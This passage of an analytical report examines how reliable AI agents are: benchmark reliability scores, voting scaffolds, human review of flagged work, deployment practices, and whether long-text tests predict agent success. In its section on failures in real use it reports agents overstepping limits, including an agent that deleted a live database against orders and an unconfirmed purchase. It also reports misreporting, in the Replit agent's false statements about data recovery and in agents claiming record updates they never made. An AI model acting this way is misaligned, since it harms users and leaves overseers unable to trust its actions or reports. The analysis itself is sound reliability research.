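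The largest gain was in following rules. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of runs, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. GPT-5.5 did so in about 6%. The remaining violations are only slightly milder, with their average severity weight falling from 0.7 to 0.6, still above the 0.5 assigned to medium harm. Wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation across all the models, which is a problem for a firm that wants an agent to pay invoices.

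Princeton reports that the 2026 models slightly improved the overall score on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors. As of late November 2026, Princeton's tracker had no model released after May, so it doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, from the data company Toloka, describes a later test in which GPT-5.6 did worse than GPT-5.5 on the same tasks, both in its success rate and over repeated runs. But Toloka ran the two models at different times, so a change in the service that supplied them could explain some of the difference.

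### How far the scores support the conclusion

Whether the gains in reliability count as small depends partly on the scale. Overall reliability, averaged over both sets of tasks, is 0.69 for Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model, and 0.87 for the top-ranked model. The success rate rose much more, from 17% to 75%, but a reliability score that starts at 0.69 has little room to rise. Reliability still lags, but by much less, if both measures are judged by how far they fall short of a perfect score. The shortfall in reliability fell by 58%, from 0.31 to 0.13, while the failure rate fell by 70%, from 83% to 25%.

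The overall score isn't fully separate from ability either. It uses the Brier score for predictability, and an agent that always reports complete confidence gets a Brier score equal to its success rate. Some of the measured rise in reliability therefore reflects a rise in ability, which supports the researchers' view that reliability lags behind.

Outcome consistency can also stay the same when an agent improves in ways a user would notice. If an agent used to fail a task every time and now succeeds every time, its consistency score doesn't change. Claude 3 Haiku, which answered 13% of GAIA questions correctly, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which answered 79%, have the same outcome consistency of 0.84.

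The paper describes five runs per task on τ-bench, but the published scores fit three. The success rate in Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* is 79.5%, which matches 62 successes in 78 runs (three on each of 26 tasks). No whole number of successes in 130 runs (five on each task) gives that rate. With three runs per task, GPT-5.5's outcome consistency of 0.829 means that it had the same result every time on 21 tasks and mixed results on five. GPT-5.2's 0.795 means mixed results on six. The two models therefore differ by a single task on this measure, which is too little to show whether consistency has improved.

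By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.2 solved 12 or 13 of the 26 tasks in every run, and GPT-5.5 solved 18 or 19. Pass^3, the chance of three successes in three attempts, rose from about 50% to about 70% in under five months. A firm choosing between the two models would call this a large gain in reliability. The Princeton team would credit most of it to ability, because GPT-5.5 can do more of the tasks.

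The researchers acknowledge that two sets of tasks are a narrow sample of what agents do. Princeton's *Agent* gives GPT-5.5's consistency as 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, a gap so wide that neither score is a safe guide to a third kind of work, such as processing invoices. The tasks were also short, with at most ten minutes for a GAIA question and five for a τ-bench conversation. The results therefore don't show what happens to reliability over hours of work, which the researchers list among the questions for future research.

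They also used only one scaffold for each set of tasks, and the choice of scaffold can greatly affect results. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes an example from the Princeton group's own leaderboard for CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. Days after the group published a result for Claude Opus 4.5, the researcher Nicholas Carlini showed that the same model did far better with Anthropic's Claude Code as its scaffold, especially after some grading errors were corrected. He compared success rates, and the effect on consistency could be larger or smaller.

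Using a model as a grader is a more limited weakness. GPT-4o judged the rule violations and their severity, so the safety scores depend on an older model's judgment of newer models' behavior. But task success was determined by comparing results with the correct answer or the correct final database, and the overall reliability score excludes safety.

The Princeton team has publicly corrected its work. Four readers pointed out that the first version of the outcome-consistency formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded four times in five got the same consistency score as one that succeeded three times in five. The team also found that agents could reach the answers to GAIA questions, in some cases by going straight to websites that host them, and it blocked the routes it had found. The general conclusion held after these corrections.

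### Whether enough ability makes reliability redundant

Someone who expects ability to keep rising quickly may think that reliability doesn't need to be measured separately. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it can report complete confidence and always be right. On this view, reliability problems are just the failures that better models haven't yet eliminated.

In an appendix, the Princeton team accepts that the argument holds for perfect agents but denies that it applies to existing ones. Models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and the team expects this to continue because people design harder tests as models improve. As long as agents are imperfect, two with the same success rate can differ in important ways. One may fail on the same tasks every time, so its developers can find and fix the failures, while the other fails on different tasks each time.

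Each side is right over a different range of success rates. An agent with an overall success rate *a* must have an outcome consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)², because the average of a set of squares is never less than the square of their average. At 99% success the minimum is 0.96, so consistency is nearly guaranteed. At 80%, roughly where the best models in the study stand, the minimum is 0.36, so agents with the same success rate can differ widely in consistency. Predictability can also differ between agents with similar success rates. In the tracker's τ-bench results, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash succeed 79.5% and 80.8% of the time, but their discrimination scores are 0.72 and 0.52. A firm could use GPT-5.5's confidence to decide which cases a person should check, but Gemini's would be almost useless for this.

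In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan raise the possibility that users might not tolerate even a 1% error rate if the errors are completely unpredictable. They think that agents working alone where the stakes are high would need to succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time before the nature of the failures stopped mattering. An agent that processes 1,000 invoices a week would make one mistake a week at the lower rate and one every two years at the higher rate. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach such rates.

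This doubt is less well supported than their measurements. They point out that a straight line through their reliability scores would reach 100% in about three years. They reject that projection because they expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be as hard as the one before, so that going from 99% to 99.9% takes as much work as going from 90% to 99%. That is plausible, but they can't test it, since none of the models they studied succeeds even 90% of the time. Todd's scoring also showed that forecasts of slow progress in AI have done badly recently. Even if each tenfold reduction is equally hard, progress need not be slow, because its speed depends on how long each reduction takes.

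### Failures in real use

People who hold this view often cite accidents. In 2025 an agent made by Replit, whose product builds software from a user's instructions, deleted a live database although the user had forbidden changes. It then gave false information about whether the data could be recovered. That same year, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, made a purchase without the confirmation that OpenAI had designed it to request. In 2026 another agent deleted a user's emails.

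In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's mistake and ordered the airline to pay damages. The chatbot had told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which was against the airline's policy. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The chatbot only gave advice, whereas an agent with access to the booking system could have issued the refund itself.

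These cases show that such failures happen, but not how often. The failure rate for Replit's agent is the number of deletions divided by the number of sessions in which the agent could have deleted a live database, and outsiders know neither number. There may have been more deletions than those made public, since a company that loses data to an agent has little reason to announce it. The number of known incidents can also rise while agents become safer, if their use grows faster than the failure rate falls.

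Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions, and they count the hours or uses over which failures could have occurred. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* explains in another appendix why this can't yet be done for agents. It is often unclear what counts as a failure, as when an agent makes the right booking change after skipping the identity check. Nobody has a list of the situations an agent will meet, since it may encounter any web page or request. The conditions also change as companies update models and tools. The paper therefore presents its scores as a practical way to compare agents, not as failure rates.

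They also argue that their measures could have given early warning of the failures at Replit and OpenAI. Testing for severe errors, for example, might have exposed the danger to databases, and testing for compliance might have caught the unconfirmed purchase. Such tests would catch fairly common failures, but a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs has less than a 1% chance of appearing in 78 runs, the number on which GPT-5.5's τ-bench scores seem to be based. Developers have since begun to test for these dangers directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has sections on accidental destruction of data and on asking users for confirmation.

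Firms can learn from the Replit case even without knowing the failure rate. The user had told the agent not to make changes, but it was still able to delete the database. Denying an agent permission to delete a database is safer than instructing it not to, because the model might not follow the instruction.

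## The view that reliability comes from the system around the model

People who hold the third view conclude from cases like Replit's that a firm should ask how often the whole system lets mistakes through, and how much damage those mistakes do, rather than whether the model can be relied on. They see a language model as another part that sometimes fails, and engineers have long built dependable systems from such parts. Memory chips flip bits and networks lose data, yet files arrive intact because other components detect and repair the errors.

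### Splitting the work and voting on each step

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this approach to an extreme. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and the researchers counted a single wrong move as failure. In earlier experiments, when leading models of 2025 had to write out the whole solution themselves, they usually managed five or six disks, and their success rate fell to zero with more.

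Meyerson's team gave each move to a fresh call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. The prompt contained the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which the scaffold passed to the next call. No call received the history of the puzzle, so the prompt didn't grow.

To catch mistakes, the scaffold sampled each move several times and accepted an answer only when it had three more votes than any other. Three matching answers were enough, but if one of the first three differed, at least five were needed. The scaffold also discarded any answer in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because long answers were often a sign of confused reasoning. Answers over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

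Suppose each answer is right with probability *p*, every wrong answer is the same, and the answers are independent. If the scaffold requires a lead of *k* votes, the chance of getting all *s* moves right is

$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}.$$

If one answer in 1,000 were wrong and there were no voting, the 20-disk puzzle would produce about a thousand mistakes. Accepting an answer only once it leads by two votes would give a 35% chance of a perfect run, and requiring a lead of three would raise that to 99.9%. Even if one answer in ten were wrong, a lead of eight would give about a 98% chance, but each move would take about ten calls.

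The actual run, which required a winning lead of three votes, made no errors. It needed at least three calls per move, or more than 3.1 million in all. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a job slightly more than doubles its cost. Splitting the work finely keeps voting affordable, because two long sequences of moves seldom match exactly. At an error rate of one in 1,000, giving each call 10,000 moves would make the job more than 10,000 times as expensive, by the researchers' formula.

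### Why the puzzle suited the method

Every prompt included the strategy, so the model never had to work out how to solve the puzzle. The next move depended only on the current position and the previous move, which fit in a few lines. A program could compare the answers exactly. Because the researchers knew the right move for every position, they could measure error rates on a sample of moves, then choose the model and the required lead before paying for the full run. They concede that ordinary code could solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether a model could carry out a plan, separately from whether it could devise one.

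Few office jobs divide into steps this neatly. A firm could handle each invoice in a separate model call, which would stop confusion over one invoice from spreading to the next. But the call that handles invoice 300 would receive nothing about invoice 12, so it couldn't detect that they were duplicates unless the scaffold checked the ledger, and someone has to foresee the problem and build in that check. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let models split up tasks themselves, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers. They leave open whether some important problems can't be split this way.

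Voting also depends on errors being independent. Across the million moves, the first two answers were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspect answers reduced these shared errors but didn't eliminate them. When the model usually gets a step wrong in the same way, voting makes an error more likely. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and a single wrong answer comes up the rest, requiring a three-vote lead cuts the right answer's chance of winning to 23%. This could be common on larger pieces of work, since agents in METR's runs tended to fail repeatedly on the same tasks.

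### Checks, reversible actions and limited permissions

An ordinary program can catch errors that several calls to the same model would share. Before each payment, it could compare the amount with the order, the bank account with the one on file, and the invoice number with those already in the ledger. The last check would catch the duplicate of invoice 12 no matter how the model had read it. But a program can check only what somebody thought to specify, and this one would pass a correctly priced invoice for goods that never arrived.

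Some mistakes will get past the checks, so designers also try to make actions reversible. A firm can hold payments for a day before releasing them, and an agent that edits software can work on a copy. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes teams that let agents write changes only in an isolated test environment, where automatic checks run before anything reaches the live system.

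Limited permissions prevent some kinds of damage altogether. One company in that study lets its fault-investigation agent read the live system but not change it, so the agent writes a report and an engineer makes the repair. Another gives its agent the same access rights as the employee using it. An invoice agent could have permission to pay only suppliers on an approved list, up to €1,000 at a time. The model would be no better at recognising fraud, but a fraudster with a convincing invoice couldn't get €400,000.

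### Handing doubtful cases to a person

Suppose an agent fails on 10% of invoices. It flags 15% of them for a person, and those include 80% of its failures. Out of 1,000 invoices, it gets 100 wrong and flags 150, of which 80 are wrong and 70 are right. The other 850 go through without review, and 20 of them are wrong, so the failure rate on unreviewed work is 20/850, or about 2.4%. In general, if the agent's failure rate is *a*, it flags a share *f* of all cases, and those contain a share *r* of its failures, the failure rate on the rest is

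$$\frac{a(1-r)}{1-f}.$$

If the agent can't tell when it is wrong, its flags are no better than random. The 150 flagged invoices then contain 15% of the failures, *r* equals *f*, and the failure rate among the rest is still 10%. The clerk still reviews 150 invoices but finds 15 mistakes instead of 80. To leave only 20 wrong invoices, the clerk would have to review 800 chosen at random.

The 80% in this example is optimistic because it corresponds to a discrimination score of 0.86, which is higher than any of the Princeton scores given above. This calculation assumes that flagged and unflagged are the only two levels of confidence and counts ties as half. The table repeats the example with two of the Princeton scores, from τ-bench's airline tasks, still assuming 100 failures and 150 flags.

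| Discrimination | Failures flagged | Failures not flagged | Failure rate without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 (the example) | 80 | 20 | 2.4% |
| 0.72 (GPT-5.5) | 55 | 45 | 5.3% |
| 0.52 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 19 | 81 | 9.5% |
| 0.50 (random flags) | 15 | 85 | 10% |

Real confidence ratings have more than two levels, and invoices aren't airline bookings, so the middle rows are only a rough guide.

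There is some evidence that agents ask for help more often when tasks are harder. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), its programming agent Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may still stop at the wrong moments.

A scaffold can flag an invoice without relying on the agent's own confidence, for example when repeated attempts disagree or an amount doesn't match. Two of the companies that Pan and colleagues interviewed use a second model to score each answer. They send low-scoring answers to experts, along with a random sample of high-scoring ones. The random sample shows whether the flags work. If the firm checked 100 of the 850 unflagged invoices, it should expect two or three mistakes with the good flags and about ten with the useless ones.

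### What a scaffold added on ARC-AGI-3

A scaffold can also change how much a model achieves. ARC-AGI-3, a test launched in March 2026, puts models in unfamiliar games without telling them the rules or the goal. The score depends on how few actions a model takes compared with people. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapted setup and 49.8% with the standard one.

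Between moves, the standard setup carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction when the conversation gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two setups for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort. At the highest level, the model scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 98.6% with the adapted one. At the low level, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%, respectively. The adapted setup also cost less at the highest level, about $17,000 compared with $26,000.

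The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives too much credit to the scaffold, which it calls a harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same two changes with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Both models scored much higher with these changes, but GPT-5.6 Sol still scored far below GPT-6 Astra, although the two results come from different sets of games.

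The successful ARC-AGI-3 scaffolds did almost the opposite of what Meyerson's team did with Hanoi, where the scaffold removed nearly all the history because the position of the disks contained everything the next call needed. In ARC-AGI-3 the model has to learn the rules as it plays, so discarding its earlier reasoning forces it to work them out again. A firm therefore can't expect a scaffold that worked elsewhere to suit its own task. The games also have fixed rules, and nobody loses money when a move goes wrong, so a high score is better evidence of ability than of reliability in a business.

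### How companies run agents

Companies that use agents mostly limit how many steps they take without human intervention. Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, concentrating on 86 systems in regular or trial use. Among the systems whose developers answered the question, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. People check the output in 74% of systems, though only 31 developers answered that question.

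Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fix the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each task but can't change the order. Only one team lets its agent explore without such constraints, and that agent runs in an isolated environment with rigorous automatic tests. The teams said they chose to give up some capability to get more control.

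They also found that switching to a better model doesn't always improve the system. Teams tune their prompts, scaffolds and tests to the behaviour of one model, and these can stop working with a newer one. Some companies therefore run old models alongside new ones. This supports the claim that reliability depends on the whole system, but it also means that a firm can't assume its test results will still hold after the next model upgrade.

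Anthropic instead had Claude classify nearly a million individual tool calls made by its customers' agents. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a job of 300 tool calls would include two or three irreversible actions.

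These figures are weak evidence of how good the supervision is, because "involved in some way" could mean that a person reads every action or clicks "approve" without looking. Human involvement was also lower on complex work (67% of tool calls) than on the simplest work (87%). Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

Beginners let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. This works for programming, where a person can usually undo a bad change, but it would work poorly for payments that leave the bank immediately.

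Anthropic concludes that models could already handle more independence than people give them. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' habits were part of the limit. Companies may also give models so little independence because they lack good ways to check longer work. The usage data can't distinguish between these two explanations.

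Both studies are now dated. Pan's teams, which came largely from the researchers' professional networks, were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, but all of them were interactive, so that study can't show how much agents do unattended.

### When checking is hard or expensive

The main objection is that all these methods need a way to recognise good work. Voting requires a majority of right answers, and a reviewer must be able to tell which answers are wrong. Pan and colleagues found that most agents used outside programming get no quick automatic feedback. For example, people may notice the insurance agent's mistakes only when a patient's approval is delayed or somebody loses money.

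Using another model as the judge may not help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but if it is right, a scaffold that keeps the highest-rated attempt would favor attempts that please the grader, even when they aren't what the user wanted. Agents also struggle to pick the best of their own attempts.

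A person may be a better judge, but the firm has to pay for the person's time. If a clerk takes five minutes to process an invoice, 1,000 invoices take 83 hours. Checking all the agent's work at four minutes per invoice would take 67 hours and save only 16. Reviewing only the 150 flagged invoices, at five minutes each, would take 12.5 hours. That saves most of the clerk's time, but it leaves 20 mistakes if the flags are good and 85 if they are random.

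The developers in Pan's survey evidently think supervision is worth the effort. Of those who had compared agents with other software or with people doing the work, 83% preferred the agents, and some of the interviewed teams reported that theirs were ten times as fast as people. But the study covered systems that had reached trial or regular use, so it would have missed projects companies dropped because checking took too long. It also doesn't establish that agents save as much time on work that is harder to judge. If a supplier explains a €20 difference by citing a discount agreed on the phone, a clerk checking the agent's decision has to call the supplier and read the contract, which is most of the work the agent was supposed to save.

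## Whether answering questions about long texts predicts success in acting

Testing an agent is expensive. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) estimates that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one task from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, costs $1.19, or about $600 for the whole set. Most ordinary test questions cost less than two cents each. If scores on questions about long texts predicted success in acting, a firm could judge an agent from a cheap written test. The rapid progress on such tests would also support the view that models can already work alone.

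### What the tests measure

The simplest long-text test, finding one planted sentence, no longer separates good models from bad ones. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Engineering*, call it largely saturated. Models do worse when the question and the sentence share no words. For example, if the text says that Alice loves salmon, a model may not find her when asked who enjoys fish. Models also do worse when the text contains many similar sentences.

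Newer tests address these weaknesses. In MRCR, the text contains several nearly identical items, and the model has to return a particular one, such as the third on a given topic, so it must find them all and keep count. LongBench v2 covers a wider range of tasks, including combining several documents and understanding a large codebase. HELMET also tests summarizing and answering with citations, and checks whether the cited source supports each claim.

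Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested ten models from 2025 on LongBench v2, HELMET and MRCR. GPT-5 scored highest on LongBench v2 (64.6%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on HELMET (63.1%) and MRCR (80.0%).

None of these tests covers the choices an invoice agent has to make for itself, such as whether to look up a supplier's bank details before paying. The agent often has to act on incomplete information, for instance when an invoice arrives before the delivery note. If it pays the wrong account, it has to detect the mistake and try to get the money back. It also has to decide when to stop looking for a missing order and ask a clerk. *AgentLongBench* (2026) adds that an agent's own decisions change the text it has to read next.

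A test that grades only the final answer can also miss failures along the way. In *Human-on-the-Bridge*, Bousetouane (2026) found agents that reported updating a record when they had not called the tool that updates it.

### Ten models on the same agent tasks

Li's team compared the long-text scores with results on General AgentBench, which combines 496 tasks from seven existing tests. The tasks cover web search, programming, using tools such as customer-service systems, and mathematical reasoning over long documents. Each model attempted them under two conditions. In one, it had only the tools meant for that kind of task. In the other, it had the tools for every kind of task and had to work out which ones it needed.

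| Model | LongBench v2 | HELMET | MRCR | Agent tasks, relevant tools | Agent tasks, all tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.6 | 51.6 | 79.1 | 60.9 | 47.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.8 | 49.2 | 35.5 | 48.4 | 45.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.3 | 50.4 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.3 | 48.0 | 33.2 | 40.9 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 53.1 | 26.3 | 27.9 | 36.4 | 32.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.3 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 44.4 | 32.4 |
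| Qwen3-235B | 58.3 | 40.8 | 40.6 | 41.5 | 30.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.1 | 27.8 | 67.4 | 44.3 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.3 | 36.9 | 39.2 | 32.9 | 29.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.8 | 12.9 | 32.8 | 36.6 | 26.1 |

Every model's average score fell when it had all the tools, by 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The extra tool descriptions made the prompts much longer, but length doesn't seem to be the main cause. Shortening the descriptions from 42,000 tokens to 24,000 hardly changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the tool-use tasks (34.8% before and 35.5% after). But the model often chose the wrong tools. On a test of everyday web browsing, about half of its calls went to tools meant for other kinds of task.

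More tools can also raise scores, as they did for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which went from 45.0% to 56.9% on the browsing test. Li and colleagues attribute such gains to models finding tools that suited the task better than ordinary web search, such as a tool that directly searches a library of AI models.

The mathematics tasks are the closest to static question answering, because the documents are already in the prompt and the model needs no tools. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best average on the long-text tests, fell from 61.3% to 24.0% on the mathematics tasks when it had all the tools. GPT-5 stayed at 64.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro could evidently read long documents well, but not reliably when it also had tools it didn't need.

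### How much ten models can show

Li's team concluded that long-text scores correlate only weakly with agent performance, apart from a moderate correlation between MRCR and the mathematics tasks. This result is hard to interpret because their method compares the size of the gap between each pair of models on each test and ignores which model was ahead. On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 points above Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the long-text tests and almost 13 points below it on the agent tasks with all tools. Their method counts this pair towards a positive correlation because both gaps are large.

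An ordinary correlation measures whether models that score higher on one test also tend to score higher on another. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the two scores rise together in a perfectly straight line. Based on each model's average in the published results, the correlation between long-text and agent scores is 0.46 with all tools and 0.69, which isn't weak, with only the relevant ones.

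But ten models are too few to estimate either number precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the first, 0.46, runs from −0.24 to 0.84, so the true correlation could be anything from weakly negative to strongly positive. Leaving out GPT-5 lowers the estimate to 0.21, and leaving out Gemini 2.5 Pro instead raises it to 0.70. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.46 from zero would take about 19 models. These ten also provide less evidence than ten independent models would, because they come from five companies, two from each, and models from the same company are likely to have similar strengths.

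The study does show that a high score on long-text questions doesn't guarantee success as an agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored less than half as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro on MRCR but was the better agent under both conditions.

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with general tests. Six models that scored 86 to 88 on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. But their MMLU scores are too close together to separate the models, so this is better evidence that MMLU has become too easy than that knowledge doesn't matter to agents.

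### More work and more attempts

An agent that answers too early might do better if it kept going. Li's team tested this with five of the ten models. Whenever an agent tried to finish, they told it to continue until its history reached a set length, between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens for most tasks. Qwen3-235B's score on web search rose from 5% at the shortest length to 20% at 112,000 tokens, then fell to 18%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on tool use fell from 49% at the shortest length to 30% at the longest. Feedback from GPT-5 raised the scores but didn't prevent the eventual decline.

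The researchers think the growing history interfered with answers that had been right. Chance also played a part, because they restarted the agents from the beginning for each length. The experiment measures what happens when agents work past the point where they would have stopped, not how they perform on a job that needs more steps. It gives firms a reason not to tell an agent to "keep checking" indefinitely, but it doesn't show that an agent processing invoices will fail at the 300th.

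Running the agent several times is another way to spend more computing power. Qwen3-235B solved 22% of the programming tasks on a single attempt, and at least one of its four attempts was correct on 40%. When it compared its attempts two at a time and kept the one it judged better, it ended up with a correct solution on 30%, capturing about two-fifths of the possible gain. Using GPT-5 as the judge generally worked less well than letting the models judge their own attempts.

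This weakens the case for scaffolds that rely on a model to choose the best attempt, except where automatic tests can choose instead.

### Predicting agent scores from short questions

Song's team predicted agent scores much more successfully by choosing the questions for that purpose. They collected results for 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on four agent tests and 19 ordinary ones. One of the agent tests, GAIA, has questions that require web browsing. The other three involve fixing software bugs or writing tests that expose them.

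The researchers selected 100 of about 44,000 ordinary questions for each agent test. On some, the models ranked in nearly the same order as on the agent test. Others also had to capture broad differences between the models. The researchers then fitted a formula to predict a model's agent score from its results on the 100 questions. To check the method, they left out one model at a time, chose the questions and fitted the formula using the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score.

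The predictions were off by 3.8 percentage points on average. They ordered 84% of pairs of models correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, averaged 0.81 and was lowest on SWE-bench Verified, at 0.67.

This is good evidence that ordinary questions can predict how models will rank as agents, but not that questions about long texts can. Long-text questions made up 38 of the 100 chosen for one programming test that includes screenshots, four of the 100 for SWE-bench Verified, and none for the other two tests. For SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks contain only text, 63 of the 100 came from tests of visual puzzles and images of web pages. Fixing a bug doesn't require solving visual puzzles, so the puzzles probably help predict rankings because they separate generally strong models from weaker ones.

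Models that score well on one test tend to score well on others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two earlier studies in which the correlation between tests averaged 0.56 and 0.73 respectively. This makes rankings fairly easy to predict, but the predictions could fail for a model with an unusual mix of strengths. They could also fail if developers trained their models on the chosen questions, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. For example, training a model on visual puzzles would raise its predicted score without improving its ability to fix bugs.

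Questions that resemble an agent's decisions may predict success in acting more reliably. Qin's team cut off records of successful agents partway through and asked the model to choose the best next step from several options or write the next command. They report that these questions predict later agent performance better than general tests do. *AgentVQA* (2026) takes a related approach with images. On spatial planning, it ranks 12 models much as an interactive test does, with a rank correlation of 0.895.

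A static test can cover the choice of what to do next if its questions include that choice, so the static format isn't necessarily the problem. But Qin's questions start from a record in which every earlier step led to success, and many include the right next step as an option. An agent working alone has to come up with that step itself, sometimes after it has already made a mistake.

### Training on long texts

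Training experiments come closer to showing cause and effect. If better reading makes a model a better agent, training it only to read should improve its actions. Xu's team built about 14,000 exercises, none involving tools, in which a model had to find scattered items, combine evidence from several documents, or solve mathematics problems whose conditions were spread through a long text. The team trained AgentCPM-Explore on these exercises. It is a small model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and its developers had already trained it to act as an agent.

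After training, the model's average on seven long-text tests rose from 45.6% to 54.6%. Its score rose from 66.1% to 70.9% on GAIA, and from 27% to 34% on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are very hard to find on the web. GAIA has 165 questions, so a gain of 4.8 points is at most eight questions. Xu and colleagues call the result preliminary because it covers one model and two agent tests. They also didn't compare the model with a copy trained for the same time on something else, so the gain could come partly from extra practice at reasoning in general.

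Both agent scores are pass@3, which counts a question as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. The success rate on a single attempt could be as low as a third of the pass@3 score, if exactly one attempt succeeded on each solved question, or as high as the score itself, if all three did. For BrowseComp, that gives a range of 9% to 27% before training and 11% to 34% afterwards. The agent solved more questions after training, but because these ranges overlap, it may not have become any more likely to succeed on the first attempt.

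*TrajLong* (Peng, Zhang et al., 2026) reports a better-controlled experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers turned records of agents' work into long-text exercises, such as reconstructing a file after a series of edits. After training on these exercises and then practicing as an agent, the model solved 54.4% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 42.1% after the agent practice alone. When the researchers replaced the exercises with the same amount of unmodified agent records, the model solved 53.6%. Nearly all of the gain on this test therefore came from the additional training material rather than from turning it into exercises. However, scores were higher with the exercises than with the unmodified records on all seven tests in this comparison, by 0.5 to 2.7 points.

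The kind of reading a model is trained on also matters. One version of the model, trained only to find particular passages, scored highest on MRCR but solved 50.9% of SWE-bench Verified, less than the version trained on raw records. Across five versions, higher MRCR scores went with higher BrowseComp scores but lower programming scores. Five versions are too few for the exact correlations to mean much, but the pattern makes sense, since searching the web relies more than fixing a bug does on picking out one passage among many similar ones.

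Peng's team also tried the exercises from *ACC* (2026), another method that turns agents' records into questions about long texts. Adding them to the agent practice raised the model's score by 6.5 points on GraphWalks, which requires following links scattered through a long text, but lowered its BrowseComp score by 2.4 points. Some reading skills evidently carry over to acting, but a gain on one long-text test doesn't guarantee a gain on a given agent task.

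### A good ranking can go with a wrong success rate

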